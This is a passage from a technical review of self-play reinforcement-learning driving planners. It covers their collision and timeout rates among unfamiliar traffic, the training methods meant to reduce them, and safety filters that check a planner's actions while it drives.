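Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which makes a policy take more of the gaps that require another driver to brake. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, waiting half a second reduces a goal reward of 1 to 0.95. Discounting would produce the value of $W$ in the example even if waiting carried no risk.

Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the speed of their plain self-play policy to discounting. It finished its runs in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for a policy that they also penalized for straying from human driving. The plain policy was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded human's position along the road but only 2.4 metres to the side of it, so it took roughly the same path at a very different speed. Their videos show it driving very fast, swerving around the replayed cars and passing through narrow gaps.

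The plain policy's crashes were also more severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in velocity at impact for each at-fault collision in 10,000 replayed scenes. The plain policy had 213 such collisions and the human-regularized policy had 62. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 miles per hour. Based on the percentages they report, about 50 of the plain policy's collisions exceeded that threshold, compared with about one for the human-regularized policy. Replayed cars don't brake before an impact, so the estimates may be too high for both policies, but the difference between the policies comes from how they drove.

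The plain PPO policy in Nocturne seems to have driven similarly. Its acceleration differed from the human driver's by 3.9 m/s² on average, in a simulator that capped both acceleration and braking at 4 m/s². People accelerate gently most of the time, so the policy must have been near full acceleration or full braking at most steps. A policy like this can cross a junction quickly, but it leaves other drivers little time to react.

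### Collisions in some traffic, timeouts in other traffic

The entry rule contains two quantities that the policy learns from the drivers it trains with, and new traffic can make either of them wrong. If the new drivers yield less than those in training, the collision risk $p$ is higher and the policy goes when it should wait. Drivers who hesitate or block the road lower the value of waiting $W$, so the policy passes up manoeuvres it should make. Suppose that $W$ has fallen from 0.95 to 0.5 because the car in front may never move. With $C = 0.5$, a manoeuvre with a 10% collision risk is worth 0.85, so the policy should now accept it. A policy that still acts as if waiting were worth 0.95 keeps waiting and may time out.

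In BehaviorBench, the kinds of failure that increased as success fell depended on the traffic. The table shows how the plain PPO planner's results on the interactive scenes changed, relative to driving among copies of itself. All columns except the last are in percentage points.

| Other drivers | Goals lost | Extra at-fault collisions | Extra road departures | Other failures | At-fault share of lost goals |
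|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 16.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 13.0 | 21% |
| SMART | 15.4 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 27% |
| Log replay | 33.2 | 20.7 | 0.6 | 11.9 | 62% |
| Aggressive | 17.6 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 18% |
| Normal | 23.2 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 17.5 | 19% |
| Cautious | 27.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 20.6 | 17% |
| Mixed | 23.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18.0 | 19% |

Replayed cars never yield, and with them most of the runs that no longer reached the goal ended in at-fault collisions. Cautious drivers yield a lot and often sit still, and they caused the most failures of other kinds. The planner, reward and scenes were the same throughout, so the difference must come from how the other cars behaved.

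The "other failures" include both timeouts and collisions that the rules don't attribute to the planner. *CounterPlay* gives the split for a different planner, a reward-conditioned one with its normal driving style, over all eight kinds of traffic on the interactive scenes. That planner completed 68.4% of runs, timed out in 23.1%, had an at-fault collision in 3.8% and had another kind of collision in 4.5%. Collisions therefore made up about a sixth of its other failures. If the same proportion held for the plain planner in IDM traffic, roughly 2 of the 13 points would be collisions and 11 would be timeouts. The plain planner drives more assertively, so its share of collisions could well be higher.

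Reliance on other drivers may cause some of these uncounted collisions. Suppose the ego vehicle in the junction example drives straight across, and the car on the main road fails to brake and hits it in the side. The BehaviorBench rules would not hold the ego vehicle at fault for pulling out, because it isn't moving sideways as it would in a lane change. It is usually at fault if its front hits the other car. The at-fault rate may therefore understate how often the planner enters gaps that are too short.

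In Nocturne, by contrast, the collision rate on the training scenes rose by 20.2 percentage points in log replay, while the goal rate fell by 20.6. Three differences from BehaviorBench's IDM test help to explain why almost all of the loss came from collisions. First, the other cars were replayed and could not yield. Second, Cornelisse and Vinitsky counted all collisions, not only at-fault ones. Third, their reward gave zero for both a timeout and a crash, so a policy had no reason to avoid risking a crash once waiting seemed unlikely to get it to the goal in time. In BehaviorBench, a timeout earns nothing for the goal, but a crash also brings a penalty of at least 0.5.

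Much of the difference between the two replay tests may come from how collisions are counted. If most of the 11.9 points of other failures in BehaviorBench's log replay were rear-end collisions, as is common in replay, its results would show nearly the same pattern as Nocturne's.

The timeouts in traffic that reacts seem to come largely from hesitation. According to *CounterPlay*, a well-trained self-play policy fails mostly by continuing to yield or staying deadlocked. In one example, the planner barely moves before a right turn among IDM cars. Switching the same planner from its normal to its aggressive style, without retraining, raised its combined score over all eight kinds of traffic from 58.5 to 69.9 out of 100 and its at-fault collision rate from 3.75% to 4.38%. The planner could apparently have completed many of the runs it had been failing by taking slightly more risk.

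Waiting can also fail when both drivers are cautious, as in the Tartu policy's standoffs during overtaking in CARLA. In another case, stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, and the policy began its turn, abandoned it and drove off along the main road. If copies of the policy had been driving those vehicles, they would probably have moved out of the way.

### Measuring accepted gaps and expectations

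Most of this evidence is about outcomes, such as who collided, who yielded and how long the run took. Published results rarely include the gaps that a policy accepted or its predictions of what the other driver would do. Cornelisse and colleagues judged following distances and yielding from videos. Cornelisse and Vinitsky did the same for 50 scenes in Nocturne and concluded that their human-regularized policy collided less because it kept more distance and anticipated the recorded drivers' actions better.

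BehaviorBench measures spacing only indirectly, through the part of its realism score that covers distances to other road users, times to collision and collisions. On the interactive scenes, the recordings score 0.87 on this part, SMART 0.82, IDM 0.76 and the plain PPO policy 0.72. By this measure, the PPO policy's interactions are the least human-like of the four, but it is unclear from the score whether it drives too close to other cars or too far away.

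Researchers could measure reliance on braking directly in a simulator. Each time the policy enters another car's path, they could save the state of the scene and run it again with that car holding its speed. The share of entries that then end in a collision is how often the policy depended on the other driver. They could also record the deceleration that each entry required, as in the junction example, and compare it with the deceleration that human drivers impose on each other in the recordings. *CounterPlay* already saves and restores scenes this way, but it changes the ego vehicle's driving style and lets the other cars react.

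PPO also trains a critic, a second output that estimates the reward the policy will collect from the current situation onward. If the critic predicts 0.99 just before the ego vehicle pulls out, but the average reward after such entries is 0.94 among new drivers, the difference shows how much the estimate depends on cooperation that these drivers don't provide. The same comparison for moments when the ego vehicle waits would show whether the critic overestimates the value of waiting, and so whether this explains the timeouts, as the entry rule suggests.

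## Training against more varied traffic

Training for longer, the simplest remedy, did not work in BehaviorBench. Distelzweig and colleagues saved their planners at intervals during self-play, up to 100 billion agent steps, and tested each saved version in the interactive scenes among PPO cars and among IDM cars. With the simple reward, the at-fault collision rate among PPO cars was close to zero at every stage. Among IDM cars it stayed about ten times as high and showed no steady decline. The gap between the two rates was even larger for a planner trained with the complex reward.

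Longer self-play mostly supplies more encounters with the same kind of driver. It also removes some variety, because the policy's earlier, clumsier versions drop out of the traffic as it improves. *CounterPlay* tested bringing them back. A reward-conditioned planner that had already trained for 100 billion steps was trained for one billion more, with earlier versions of the policy driving some of the cars. Its combined score on the interactive scenes, averaged over the eight kinds of traffic, rose from 58.5 to 58.7. One billion steps of ordinary self-play also produced 58.7.

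The ordinary self-play lowered the average at-fault collision rate from 3.75% to 2.17% of runs without reducing the number of completed runs. This extra training used a low and shrinking learning rate, which may have steadied the policy. *CounterPlay* reports scores, but not collision rates, for each kind of traffic. The scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points among IDM cars and aggressive, normal, cautious and mixed variants of the planner, and fell by 1.6 to 2.2 points in PPO, SMART and replayed traffic. More self-play can therefore make a planner safer on average while lowering its scores among some unfamiliar drivers.

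A method may lower the collision rate in every kind of traffic, or it may bring the rates in different kinds of traffic closer together, which lowers the collision ratio. Some of the methods below do only one of these.

### Random driver parameters

Giving every car its own settings varies rule-based traffic with little effort. *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (Lin, Xie and Liu, 2024) did this in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. It drew seven settings for each new car from bell curves, including IDM headway time (0.5 to 1.5 seconds), maximum acceleration and eagerness to change lanes.

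Lin and colleagues trained one merging policy in this randomised traffic, one in SUMO's default traffic, and one in "high-fidelity" traffic from another simulator, LimSim. Every half second, a LimSim car near the ego vehicle compares possible five-second paths and picks the best-scoring one. Its speeds and following distances resemble recorded ones, but an algorithm still controls it. Each policy then drove 1,000 merges in each kind of traffic. Lin and colleagues count any run without a collision as a success, so the collision rates below are 100% minus their success rates, and timeouts don't appear separately.

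| Test traffic | Trained in default (%) | Trained in high-fidelity (%) | Trained in randomised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.5 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| High-fidelity | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Randomised | 44.0 | 33.3 | 0.7 |

The first two policies provide the crossed comparison that is missing for BehaviorBench, with each policy tested in its own traffic and in the other's. The measure of unfamiliarity from that comparison is

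$$U = \frac{4.8 \times 23.6}{1.5 \times 2.5} \approx 30$$

with a 95% interval of about 15 to 61. This corresponds to an average factor of about 5.5 for each policy when it moves to the other's traffic, after general difficulty cancels out. The interval covers only the luck of the test runs, since each figure appears to come from a single trained policy.

In high-fidelity traffic, which was new to it, the randomised policy collided in 1.8% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the policy trained in default traffic. It did at least as well as the policy trained in high-fidelity traffic. In default traffic, however, it collided in 8.4% of runs, over five times as often as the default policy and 12 times as often as in the randomised traffic it trained in. Randomisation therefore did not lower collision rates everywhere or reliably reduce the ratio of the collision rate in unfamiliar traffic to that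 in training traffic.

The poor result in default traffic is surprising, because most of the default settings lie in the middle of the random ranges. One lane-changing setting is an exception. Its default is 1, but the randomised cars' values came from a distribution centred on 50, so almost none were near the default. This difference may not explain the poor result, as lane changes could matter little at a merge.

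Randomisation had no such drawback on a two-lane freeway. The randomised policy collided in 0.0% of runs in default traffic, 0.1% in high-fidelity traffic and 0.6% in randomised traffic, compared with 0.0%, 1.1% and 19.6% for the default policy. When Lin and colleagues raised the density of the high-fidelity traffic by about 40%, the default policy's collision rate rose to 33.5%, while the randomised policy's stayed at or below 0.2%. The randomised policy was only about 4% slower in the densest traffic, so it did not avoid collisions by driving very slowly.

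Randomisation adds almost no training time. Training the merging policy took an hour on one desktop graphics card with or without it, compared with 3.5 hours in high-fidelity traffic. The main limitation of randomisation is that every car still follows the same formulas, so changing the headway or acceleration cannot make an IDM car hesitate at a junction or react to a vehicle crossing its path.

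### Reward conditioning and GigaFlow

Reward conditioning varies the drivers' goals instead of the constants in a formula. In the version that Distelzweig and colleagues trained, a car's random collision weight ranges from 0 to 3, the speed that triggers a penalty from 5 to 50 m/s, and the minimum time to collision from 0 to 10 seconds. About one driver in ten therefore has a collision weight below 0.3, a tenth of the maximum.

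This gives the planner a reason to tell drivers apart, which plain self-play does not. Let $c$ be another driver's settings, which the planner can't observe, and let $h$ be what it has seen of that driver so far. The best available prediction of the driver's next action is

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s, h) = \int \pi(a \mid s, c)\; p(c \mid h)\; dc$$

At the start of an episode, $p(c \mid h)$ covers the whole range of settings. If the other car then brakes early for someone else, low collision weights become less likely. A planner with a memory can learn to use such clues, and PPO training reinforces this because the drivers now differ. The Tartu planners discussed earlier also encountered drivers with random collision weights, but they had no memory and still relied too heavily on others to cooperate.

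The range doesn't include inattentive or slow-reacting drivers, because every driver chooses actions from accurate positions ten times a second, whatever its reward weights. It also doesn't include any driver like an IDM car, which ignores everything outside its own lane.

In IDM traffic, the conditioned planner accordingly did only slightly better than the plain PPO planner. With its normal style on the interactive scenes, its at-fault collision rate was 3.7%, compared with 4.0% for the plain planner, a difference of three collisions in 1,000 runs. The two planners also differ in their rewards and available actions. Distelzweig and colleagues don't report the corresponding rate for the conditioned planner driving among copies of itself, so its collision ratio is unknown.

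The averages over all eight kinds of traffic differ more. The conditioned planner that *CounterPlay* started from had at-fault collisions in 3.75% of interactive runs, compared with an average of 6.1% for the plain planner. But it completed 68.4% of its runs, while the plain planner completed 77.3%. Per 100 completed runs, the conditioned planner had 5.5 at-fault collisions and the plain one had 7.9. Much of the improvement probably comes from log replay, where the plain planner did worst. The conditioned planner's combined score was 18.6 points higher than the plain planner's in log replay and 3.9 points higher in IDM traffic.

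*Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach to driving with GigaFlow, a system trained on a much larger scale. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, its training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Their own planners trained for about 317 years of driving. That is about 90 million km, or one eighteenth of GigaFlow's distance, assuming a speed of 9 m/s, which is roughly the conditioned planner's average among IDM cars. Conditioning may need the larger scale to work well in unfamiliar traffic, but nobody has published a collision curve that would show this.

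nuPlan tests GigaFlow outside its training, because GigaFlow learned only from self-play and nuPlan's reactive cars follow IDM. It scored 93.8 out of 100 on Val14, the most widely used set of nuPlan scenes. A plain PPO planner that Distelzweig and colleagues trained in self-play on nuPlan maps scored 67.2, but it lost many points for uncomfortable driving, which its simple reward did not penalise. The rule-based PDM scored 92.1 although it cannot change lanes, so a high score on these scenes requires little skill at negotiating with other drivers. The score also combines collisions, progress and comfort, so it can't be converted into a collision ratio.

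### A penalty for departing from human driving

Human-Regularized PPO, or HR-PPO, draws the learned policy towards human habits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky first trained a reference policy $\tau$ to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second policy $\pi$ in self-play by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

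Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed, $o$ is the current observation and $\lambda$ is 0.06. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It becomes large when the learned policy gives a very low probability to an action a human driver would often take. If the reference policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the learned policy with probability 0.01, braking alone adds 0.5 × ln 50, or 1.96, to the sum. Raising the learned policy's probability of braking to 0.4 reduces that term to 0.11.

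In self-play, the penalty keeps every copy of the planner closer to human driving, so each one also trains among more human-like partners. The table compares collision rates in Nocturne, counting all collisions. The last two rows show a policy trained with the penalty directly in log replay and the imitation policy without any reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Scenes | Collisions among copies (%) | Collisions in log replay (%) | Collision ratio | Goal rate in log replay (%) |
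|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, self-play | Training | 4.0 | 24.2 | 6.1 | 72.8 |
| HR-PPO, self-play | Training | 3.0 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 83.8 |
| PPO, self-play | New | 8.9 | 27.3 | 3.1 | 67.4 |
| HR-PPO, self-play | New | 6.4 | 14.7 | 2.3 | 76.3 |
| HR-PPO, log replay | New | 10.3 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 72.7 |
| Imitation only | New | 14.1 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 44.0 |

With the penalty, self-play produced lower collision rates in both kinds of traffic and a smaller ratio between them. On the training scenes, the rise in collision rate under log replay shrank from 20.2 percentage points to 7.1. On the 10,000 new scenes, it shrank from 18.4 points to about 8.3. The new scenes are the better guide because neither policy had trained on them.

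Self-play with the penalty achieved a higher goal rate than training directly against the recordings, which supports Cornelisse and Vinitsky's conclusion that it works better. However, the replay-trained HR-PPO policy collided less often in log replay (11.4% against 14.7% on new scenes). The imitation policy drives worst despite having the best ratio in the table, because it reaches its goal less than half the time.

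Log replay is also a favourable test for this method, because the replayed drivers come from the same dataset as the drivers that the penalty trains the policy to imitate. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest future tests against IDM cars and policies from other training runs.

SPICED, a successor from the 2026 study by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, also made the planner safer in both settings but widened the collision ratio.

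*CounterPlay* tests an adapted version of SPICED more widely. It trained the conditioned planner for another billion steps with a human-driving penalty and compared the result with a billion steps of ordinary self-play. These are the differences in combined score, in points out of 100, for traffic outside the planner's own family.

| Other drivers | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
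| IDM | −6.0 | +4.0 |
| PPO | −2.3 | +2.9 |
| SMART | +3.0 | +3.1 |
| Log replay | +2.2 | −3.4 |

The penalty based on human driving improved results on both sets only in SMART traffic, where one would expect it to help. In IDM traffic, it improved results on the easier scenes but worsened them on the harder ones. The adaptation began only after 100 billion steps without human data, and it might work better from the start.

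### Mixing recorded, rule-based and learned drivers

Training can also combine several kinds of traffic. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a planner trained with PPO in simulated scenes from nuPlan. In half of the scenes, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and in the other half, an approximation of IDM controlled them. Pedestrians always repeated their recorded movements.

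The simulator sometimes made a car brake hard in front of the ego vehicle, which is rare in recordings. At the start of a scene, each car ahead in roughly the same lane had a 3% chance of becoming a candidate for hard braking. Each candidate then had a 5% chance of braking at every step, so it started braking after four seconds on average. It braked at up to 10 m/s² until it stopped. This keeps a planner from learning to rely on the car ahead to slow gently.

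Xiaomi's team also reduced an artefact of replay. Some recorded cars enter a scene late, and the ego vehicle may already be where one is due to appear. The simulator adds a late car only if the ego vehicle is within five metres of its own recorded position, faces roughly the recorded direction, and would not overlap with the new car.

Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The published settings imply about 52 billion steps of 0.2 seconds each, or about 330 years of driving. This is close to the plain PPO planner's 317 years, but the training used about 12 times as much processor time.

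These are DriveRL's nuPlan scores, next to those of PDM and the recorded human drive.

| Scenes | Traffic | DriveRL | PDM | Recorded human drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Log replay | 95.2 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| Val14 | IDM | 94.3 | 92.1 | 80.3 |
| Test14-hard | Log replay | 90.0 | 65.1 | 86.0 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 89.2 | 75.2 | 68.8 |

DriveRL's score changed by less than one point between the two kinds of traffic, even on the hard scenes, so a single policy can handle both well. But DriveRL had trained in both, so the result doesn't show how it would do among drivers of a third kind. The learned SMART cars that Hagedorn and colleagues put into nuPlan would be a suitable test. DriveRL's reward is also lower at every step when the time to collision is short, so its margins may come as much from the reward as from the mixed traffic.

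The simulator could also add self-play by letting the policy drive some of the background cars. *DriveZero* describes the benefit on nuPlan as small and attributes this to the benchmark, where interacting more naturally with the IDM cars brings no reward. This is plausible, but it also means that nuPlan can't show whether self-play improves driving among people. For Xiaomi's tests on public roads, the team trained DriveRL with self-play on its own recordings. It reports a demonstration in dense city traffic but gives no collision or intervention rates.

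### Generated collisions

Dangerous encounters are rare in recordings, so several methods create them artificially. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, start with a collision and work backwards. Their method, COSTER, adds one car to a recorded Waymo scene in four steps:

1. A network divides the map into small regions and predicts how likely each one is to contain a vehicle, and that vehicle's likely position, speed and size.
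2. The method picks the moment at which the predicted speeds around the ego vehicle are most varied.
3. It places a new car in a likely region and slides it along until it touches the ego vehicle.
4. A second network generates the car's path backwards in time from the moment of contact, taking account of the vehicles around it.

The measure of variety in the second step is the entropy

$$H_t = -\sum_i \bar p_t(i)\,\log \bar p_t(i)$$

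where $\bar p_t(i)$ is the predicted share of vehicles in speed band $i$ at time $t$. If every nearby car should be in the same band, $H_t$ is zero. If the cars are equally likely to be in any of four bands, it is 1.39. High values indicate places where fast and slow traffic meet.

The new car's generated path collides with the ego vehicle's recorded path. When a learning planner drives the ego vehicle, it can brake or steer away, but it can't count on the new car to make room. This addresses the reliance on other drivers that self-play encourages.

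Kim and Choi trained planners on 1,000 scenes from each of several scene-generation methods and tested them on 200 ordinary Waymo scenes and a harder set. CAT and SEAL turn an existing car into the attacker. Adv-BMT and COSTER insert a new car and work backwards from the point of contact, but only Adv-BMT chooses that point at random.

| Training scenes | Ordinary scenes: collisions (%) | Hard scenes: collisions (%) | Hard scenes: route completed (%) |
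|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 17 | 32 | 30 |
| CAT | 18 | 33 | 29 |
| SEAL | 16 | 27 | 35 |
| Adv-BMT | 20 | 38 | 26 |
| COSTER | 15 | 22 | 41 |

On the hard scenes, COSTER lowered the collision rate by 10 percentage points, or 31%, and raised route completion by 11 points. On the ordinary scenes, the collision rate fell by two points, which is only about four fewer collisions in 200 runs. The planner's collision rate on hard scenes went from 1.9 times its rate on ordinary scenes to 1.5 times.

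The hard set consists of real Waymo scenes in the top fifth of a risk score, so a collision ratio between the hard and ordinary sets reflects a change in the scenes rather than in the drivers' policies. The planners were also far weaker than those in BehaviorBench, since even the best one left the road in 22% of the ordinary scenes, so it is unclear whether COSTER would help a planner that already drives well.

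Training on dangerous scenes can be useless or harmful, as it was with the other methods. CAT made almost no difference, and Adv-BMT made the planner collide more often on both sets. The cars that Adv-BMT inserted left the road in 62% of its scenes, compared with 10% for COSTER. Practice at avoiding such cars may teach a planner little about avoiding cars that follow the road.

### Retrying failures in another style

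*CounterPlay* changes what the planner learns from its failures without changing the traffic. It uses reward conditioning to retry a failed run in a different driving style.

During ordinary self-play, the simulator saves the full state of the scene every half second. When a run ends in a collision, a road departure or a timeout, the method looks for the point at which the prospects began to worsen. It finds this point from the critic's estimates of future reward. Among the saved states from the last six seconds or so before the failure, let $V_{\max}$ be the critic's highest estimate and $V_f$ its estimate at the failure. The method returns to the latest saved state whose estimate is at least

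$$V_{\text{thr}} = V_{\max} - 0.5\,(V_{\max} - V_f)$$

If the estimates fell from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, it restarts from the last state with an estimate of at least 0.5.

The simulator then replays the original style once and tries five others: cautious, normal, aggressive and two in between. All the attempts use the same random draws, so differences in outcome come mainly from the style. The other cars react to each attempt. A retry qualifies only if the ego vehicle reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle has a new accident, or an earlier one, compared with the original style. The condition on other vehicles prevents the planner from learning recoveries that protect the ego vehicle by endangering others.

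Because a retry can succeed by luck, the simulator runs it again with fresh random draws. About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the second run, so roughly one in three of the failures examined produced a training example. The planner then learns to reproduce the successful actions while set to its normal style. The training loss is the PPO loss plus half the average divergence between the action probabilities in the successful retry and those of the normal style. The whole procedure, including the rejected retries, uses one billion steps, which is 1% of the planner's original training.

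Most of the improvement came from runs in which the original planner had timed out. On the interactive scenes, the retrained planner completed 46% of these runs, compared with 5% after ordinary extra self-play. On the random scenes, the figures were 67% and 7%. The planner's overall completion rate on the interactive scenes rose from 68.4% to 79.0%.

The effect on collisions depends on the driving style at test time. The table shows the combined score and at-fault collision rate on the interactive scenes, averaged over the eight kinds of traffic. The last planner learned to imitate its own aggressive style, without any search for recoveries.

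| Planner | Normal: score | Normal: at-fault (%) | Halfway: score | Halfway: at-fault (%) | Aggressive: score | Aggressive: at-fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 58.5 | 3.75 | 64.2 | 4.03 | 69.9 | 4.38 |
| More self-play | 58.7 | 2.17 | 64.7 | 2.75 | 69.5 | 3.12 |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57 | 73.6 | 1.79 | 73.6 | 1.92 |
| Imitating the aggressive style | 65.4 | 4.46 | 70.1 | 4.62 | 66.2 | 5.08 |

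In the normal style, additional self-play gave a slightly lower at-fault rate than CounterPlay, but the 0.4-point difference is uncertain with three training runs each. Both methods had about 3.2 at-fault collisions per 100 completed runs, compared with 5.5 before, so CounterPlay increased completions without increasing at-fault collisions per completed run. In the two bolder styles, CounterPlay had a higher score and a lower at-fault rate than additional self-play.

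Imitating the aggressive style produced most of the gain in the normal-style score, which again suggests that hesitation had kept the score low. But imitation led to an at-fault rate of 4.46%, against 2.57% for CounterPlay, so selecting safe recoveries was worth the effort. Skipping the second run barely changed the score but raised the at-fault rate to 3.1%.

This training included no IDM, SMART, PPO or replayed cars, so the test is broader than those of the other methods. *CounterPlay* concludes that the planner became more robust to unfamiliar drivers, because its lead over ordinary extra self-play was larger in some unfamiliar traffic than in traffic related to the planner. However, ordinary self-play had made the planner worse in PPO, SMART and replayed traffic, which inflates that lead. Compared with the original planner, the score rose about equally in both groups, by an average of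 8.0 points in the four unfamiliar kinds of traffic and 8.2 points in the four related ones. Whether the method narrowed the collision ratio cannot be calculated without collision rates for each kind of traffic.

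## Checking and overriding the policy while it drives

Engineers can also leave a trained policy unchanged and check its actions before the car carries them out, with another program ready to take over. But the check needs its own prediction of what the other cars will do, and in unfamiliar traffic that prediction can be as wrong as the policy.

### Combining PDM with the PPO policy

Distelzweig and colleagues built such a planner, PDM+PPO, from the rule-based PDM and a PPO policy trained with the simple reward. At every step it goes through this procedure:

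1. It runs PDM, which scores its 15 rule-based proposals against a four-second constant-velocity forecast. A proposal scores zero if it leads to a collision, leaves the road or makes no progress.
2. If any proposal scores above zero, the car follows the best one.
3. If all 15 score zero, the planner takes the PPO policy's eight most probable actions and simulates each for one second against the constant-velocity forecast. It scores the results for collisions, road departures, progress, comfort and lane-keeping, and the car carries out the best action.

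The learned policy therefore controls the car only when the rules offer no way to proceed. The procedure has no emergency stop, so the car carries out one of the eight actions even if they all score zero.

The table compares this hybrid with plain PPO on the interactive scenes, in percentages of runs.

| Other drivers | At-fault collision: PPO | At-fault collision: hybrid | Off road: PPO | Off road: hybrid | Goal: PPO | Goal: hybrid |
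|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| IDM | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 |
| Log replay | 21.2 | 11.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63.7 | 70.2 |
| Aggressive | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 79.3 | 73.9 |
| Normal | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 73.7 | 67.1 |
| Cautious | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 69.6 | 60.1 |
| Mixed | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 73.3 | 65.0 |

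The hybrid had fewer at-fault collisions in every kind of traffic. Among IDM cars, the at-fault collision rate fell by a factor of five (95% interval about 2 to 11), but the goal rate also fell, by 3.5 percentage points. By subtraction, failures other than at-fault collisions and road departures rose from 15.4% to 22.4% of runs, and most of these were probably timeouts. In log replay, the hybrid also had a higher goal rate.

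Among cautious drivers, the benefit disappears when road departures are counted along with at-fault collisions. Together they made up 7.5% of the hybrid's runs and 7.4% of plain PPO's.

The hybrid cut the collision rate by roughly half in both kinds of traffic, so the collision ratio between PPO traffic and log replay is still about 38 (interval 12 to 120), compared with 42 for plain PPO. The rise in collision rate shrank from 20.7 to 11.2 percentage points. In the random scenes, the ratio was also similar, at 34 compared with 32 for plain PPO, and the rise shrank from 9.2 to 6.5 points.

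When PDM drove alone, it was at fault in only 3.1% of the replayed interactive scenes, so most of the hybrid's collisions there probably happened after the PPO policy took over. The ratio fell furthest in IDM traffic, from 8.0 to 2.7, but the surrounding cars in that traffic follow the same formula as PDM's proposals.

The percentages again appear to come from a single, slightly lucky training run. Its combined score in IDM traffic was 59.2, while the mean of three runs was 57.1.

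### Looking further ahead

Looking more than one second ahead did not help the planner in dense traffic. When Distelzweig and colleagues varied how long the planner simulates the PPO actions, the combined score on the interactive scenes peaked at short horizons and declined gradually beyond one second. On the random scenes, the score levelled off after half a second. Even a four-second simulation took well under the tenth of a second available per step, so computing time did not limit how far ahead the planner could look.

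They attribute the decline to the forecast, in which the other cars never respond to the ego vehicle. In the earlier junction example, a car 40 metres away at 15 m/s reaches the crossing point after 2.7 seconds, while the ego vehicle needs 3.5 seconds to clear the lane. A four-second check rejects this entry because the forecast leaves out the other driver's braking, whereas a one-second check accepts it because the other car is still 25 metres away when the simulation ends.

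The four-second check makes the ego vehicle wait unnecessarily if the other driver brakes readily, while the one-second check lets it pull out in front of a replayed car. The planner repeats the check as the ego vehicle moves, but the one-second forecast doesn't show a collision until the ego vehicle has been moving for 1.7 seconds. By then the other car is less than 15 metres away, and the ego vehicle may already be in the other car's lane.

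Choosing a horizon therefore involves assuming how much other drivers will cooperate, and the best value depends on the traffic. The published comparison uses the combined score, so the horizon's effect on collisions alone is unclear.

### Keeping a way to stop

A check can also intervene too late for the ego vehicle to stop if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a filter lets the gap to a stationary car shrink by at most a fifth in each tenth of a second. At 15 m/s the ego vehicle covers 1.5 metres per step, so the filter first intervenes 7.5 metres from the stationary car. But the ego vehicle needs almost 19 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

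Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, address this with a filter called BH-CBF. For each state $x$, it computes $B(x)$, the smallest safety margin that would occur if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. It permits an action only if the next state $x'$ satisfies

$$B(x') \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x)$$

where $\lambda$, at most 1, sets how fast the margin may shrink. If $B$ starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, so the vehicles can always still brake to a safe stop. When the policy proposes an action that fails the test, the filter looks for a similar one that passes, and brakes if it finds none.

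Xu and colleagues tested the filter on half-trained policies that collided often. Without a filter, the policies had 1.39 collisions per kilometre, including contacts with lane boundaries. A filter with the same vehicle shapes but only a one-step condition reduced this to 0.61, and the best one-step filter from earlier work reduced it to 0.25. With BH-CBF, the policies had no collisions in 60 one-minute runs, half of them on a map new to the policies. The number of vehicles reaching their exits rose from 0.87 to 1.20 per second, so the filter did not prevent collisions by stopping the traffic.

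However, this changed the roads but not how other drivers behaved, because every vehicle drove with the same policy and filter. The guarantee holds only if all vehicles broadcast their states and routes without delay and obey the filter. Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic with human drivers to future work.

In a comparison with human drivers, a filtered policy replaced every driver in recordings of 1,264 vehicles at a German roundabout. No vehicle collided, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because the filtered vehicles entered smaller gaps. They had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers had the same chance at 3.89 seconds.

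The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it allows an entry that forces a circulating car to brake. In one example, the circulating car slowed from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. A human driver who needed one second to react to an entry 1.39 seconds ahead would have only about 0.4 seconds left to brake. The filter therefore relies on other drivers much as a self-play policy does, although its assumption is explicit.

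### Detecting unfamiliar behaviour

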